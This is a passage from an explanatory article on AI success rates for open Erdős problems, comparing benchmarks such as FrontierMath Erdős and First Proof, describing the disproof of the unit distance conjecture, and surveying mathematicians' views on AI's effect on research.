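| AlphaProof Nexus, integer sequences | 492 conjectures | 44 | 9% | Lean proof that passed human review |
| OpenAI's October release | About 4,000 problems from many fields | 372 | About 9% | Solution or progress, with or without Lean |

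AlphaProof Nexus has rates of 2.5% and 9%, depending on the problems, and that difference is about as large as any between the systems. Astra's 3% on problems that Bloom picked for their difficulty is probably a greater achievement than AlphaProof Nexus's 2.5% on problems that volunteers had happened to formalize. A result that OpenAI counted as progress would have scored nothing in the other tests.

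AI does much better on problems that somebody has already solved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of extremely hard problems with known answers. In the second round of First Proof, another test, mathematicians contributed ten problems from their own research that they had solved but never posted online. Expert referees passed at least one AI solution for seven of them. Because the problems in both tests had already been solved, they were certain to be solvable by known methods or something close to them, whereas an open Erdős problem may not be.

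Of the table's four tests, only FrontierMath Erdős allows a fair comparison between models, because all of them were given the same problems and the same budget. Even there, the ranking could depend on Bloom's taste in problems. Seven of the problems he chose concern Sidon sets, in which no two pairs of numbers have the same sum. One good idea about Sidon sets could conceivably solve several of them, though Bloom would be surprised if it solved all seven.

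### Why do Erdős problems suit AI?

Many of AI's best-known mathematical successes have been on Erdős problems, partly because people have tried AI on them so often. Bloom's database lists hundreds of open questions, many short enough to paste into a chatbot. An amateur can work through a batch in an afternoon, as Price did.

Erdős problems also suit AI because most belong to number theory or combinatorics, where Mathlib already has the necessary definitions and a proof often breaks into steps that a system can attempt separately. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* gives these as reasons why the successes it reports cluster in such fields. AI would have fewer of these advantages in research that requires a whole new theory.

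Many of the problems had also received little attention. The label "open" doesn't show whether dozens of experts have tried a problem and failed or hardly anyone has tried it. Bloom has criticised the use of his website as a benchmark for this reason. An AI system that solves ten neglected problems may have achieved less than one that solves a single famous problem.

Tao had earlier put AI's success rate on Erdős problems at only 1–2%, mostly on the easier ones, The Decoder reports. This rate tends to fall as AI solves the easier problems, because those left for later systems are harder. A steady 2% over several years could therefore mean that AI had improved a great deal.

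### The unit distance problem

AI can have a low average success rate and still produce major individual results. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. DeepMind's paper, with solutions to nine of 353 problems, appeared the next day.

The problem is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A large square grid with a spacing of 1 has about two such pairs per point, one horizontal and one vertical. A grid with a spacing of 1/5 has about six per point, because two points are one unit apart when they differ by five steps in one direction, or by three steps in one direction and four in the other (3² + 4² = 5²). Other spacings give still more, but the number per point grows extremely slowly. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than these grids, but OpenAI's model found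 one that does.

The argument used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. According to Quanta Magazine, human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks, and others used related techniques to solve more problems within days. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) reports that a group including Noga Alon and Tim Gowers checked and simplified the proof. Gowers, a Fields medallist, considered it good enough for the strongest journals.

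Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes results like this as an "existence proof" because they show that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics, but not how often it can. The announcement came from OpenAI itself, and Epoch AI complains that AI companies have disclosed little about the experiments behind such results.

The case also shows how tests that count failures can miss correct ideas. A model that found the same argument during FrontierMath Erdős would almost certainly have run out of money before finishing the 1.2 million lines of Lean code, and Epoch AI would have recorded a failure. The low success rates on that test therefore understate how often AI finds a correct idea, though nobody knows by how much.

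### What do mathematicians make of it?

Few mathematicians now seem to doubt that the results are important. TechSpot quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, who wrote that one of OpenAI's October results, an advance related to the Riemann hypothesis, "would be an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked" if a human had done it. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that the October release shocked even the most determined sceptics. One colleague, who had always calmly met the writer's enthusiasm about AI with a counterexample, said he had chosen a good time to retire.

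People agree much less about whether it is good for mathematics. More than two dozen Fields medallists signed an open letter, "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics", warning that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of research. An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI helped set up went further and asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. OpenAI followed the group's advice on how to publish its results but rejected this request, arguing that it needs such tests to develop tools for mathematics and other sciences.

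The mathematicians have a point, since TechSpot reports that OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. But stopping the tests would remove evidence about what the models can do. Epoch AI's work with Astra suggests a reasonable compromise, because although the model was unreleased and closed, Epoch AI chose the problems, published its methods and reported the failures.

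Tao thinks the trouble lies in what mathematicians have been rewarding. In the past, solving a hard problem also led people to develop new techniques, train students in them and eventually write textbooks, so the number of solved problems was a decent measure of overall progress. If AI can produce the solution without the rest, the count stops being a good measure, and Tao expects proofs to accumulate faster than people can check, explain or absorb them. He writes that journals, hiring committees and prizes all developed when proofs were scarce.

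He also worries about proofs that are too polished. As a young man he struggled through a difficult 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain and covered a page of it in frustrated notes, but doing so taught him how Bourgain thought. In a human proof, a clumsy passage often shows where the author struggled and where the reader should slow down. AI may smooth these passages over, making the text hard to learn from even though it is easy to read.

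In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, Williamson (2026) likewise writes that the new systems force mathematicians to confront honestly what they do and value. More encouragingly, some of DeepMind's collaborators found that even failed attempts by AlphaProof Nexus helped them understand a problem, because the Lean outline separated the steps that were certain from the ones still missing.

These tests don't measure the ability to ask a good question, because every success rate here depends on a list of questions that people had already written down. Erdős was as famous for his problems as for his theorems. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that working out what the crucial lemmas should say is often much harder than proving them. An AI system could solve all 68 of Bloom's problems without having to work out what to prove in a field where nobody yet knows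 what to ask.
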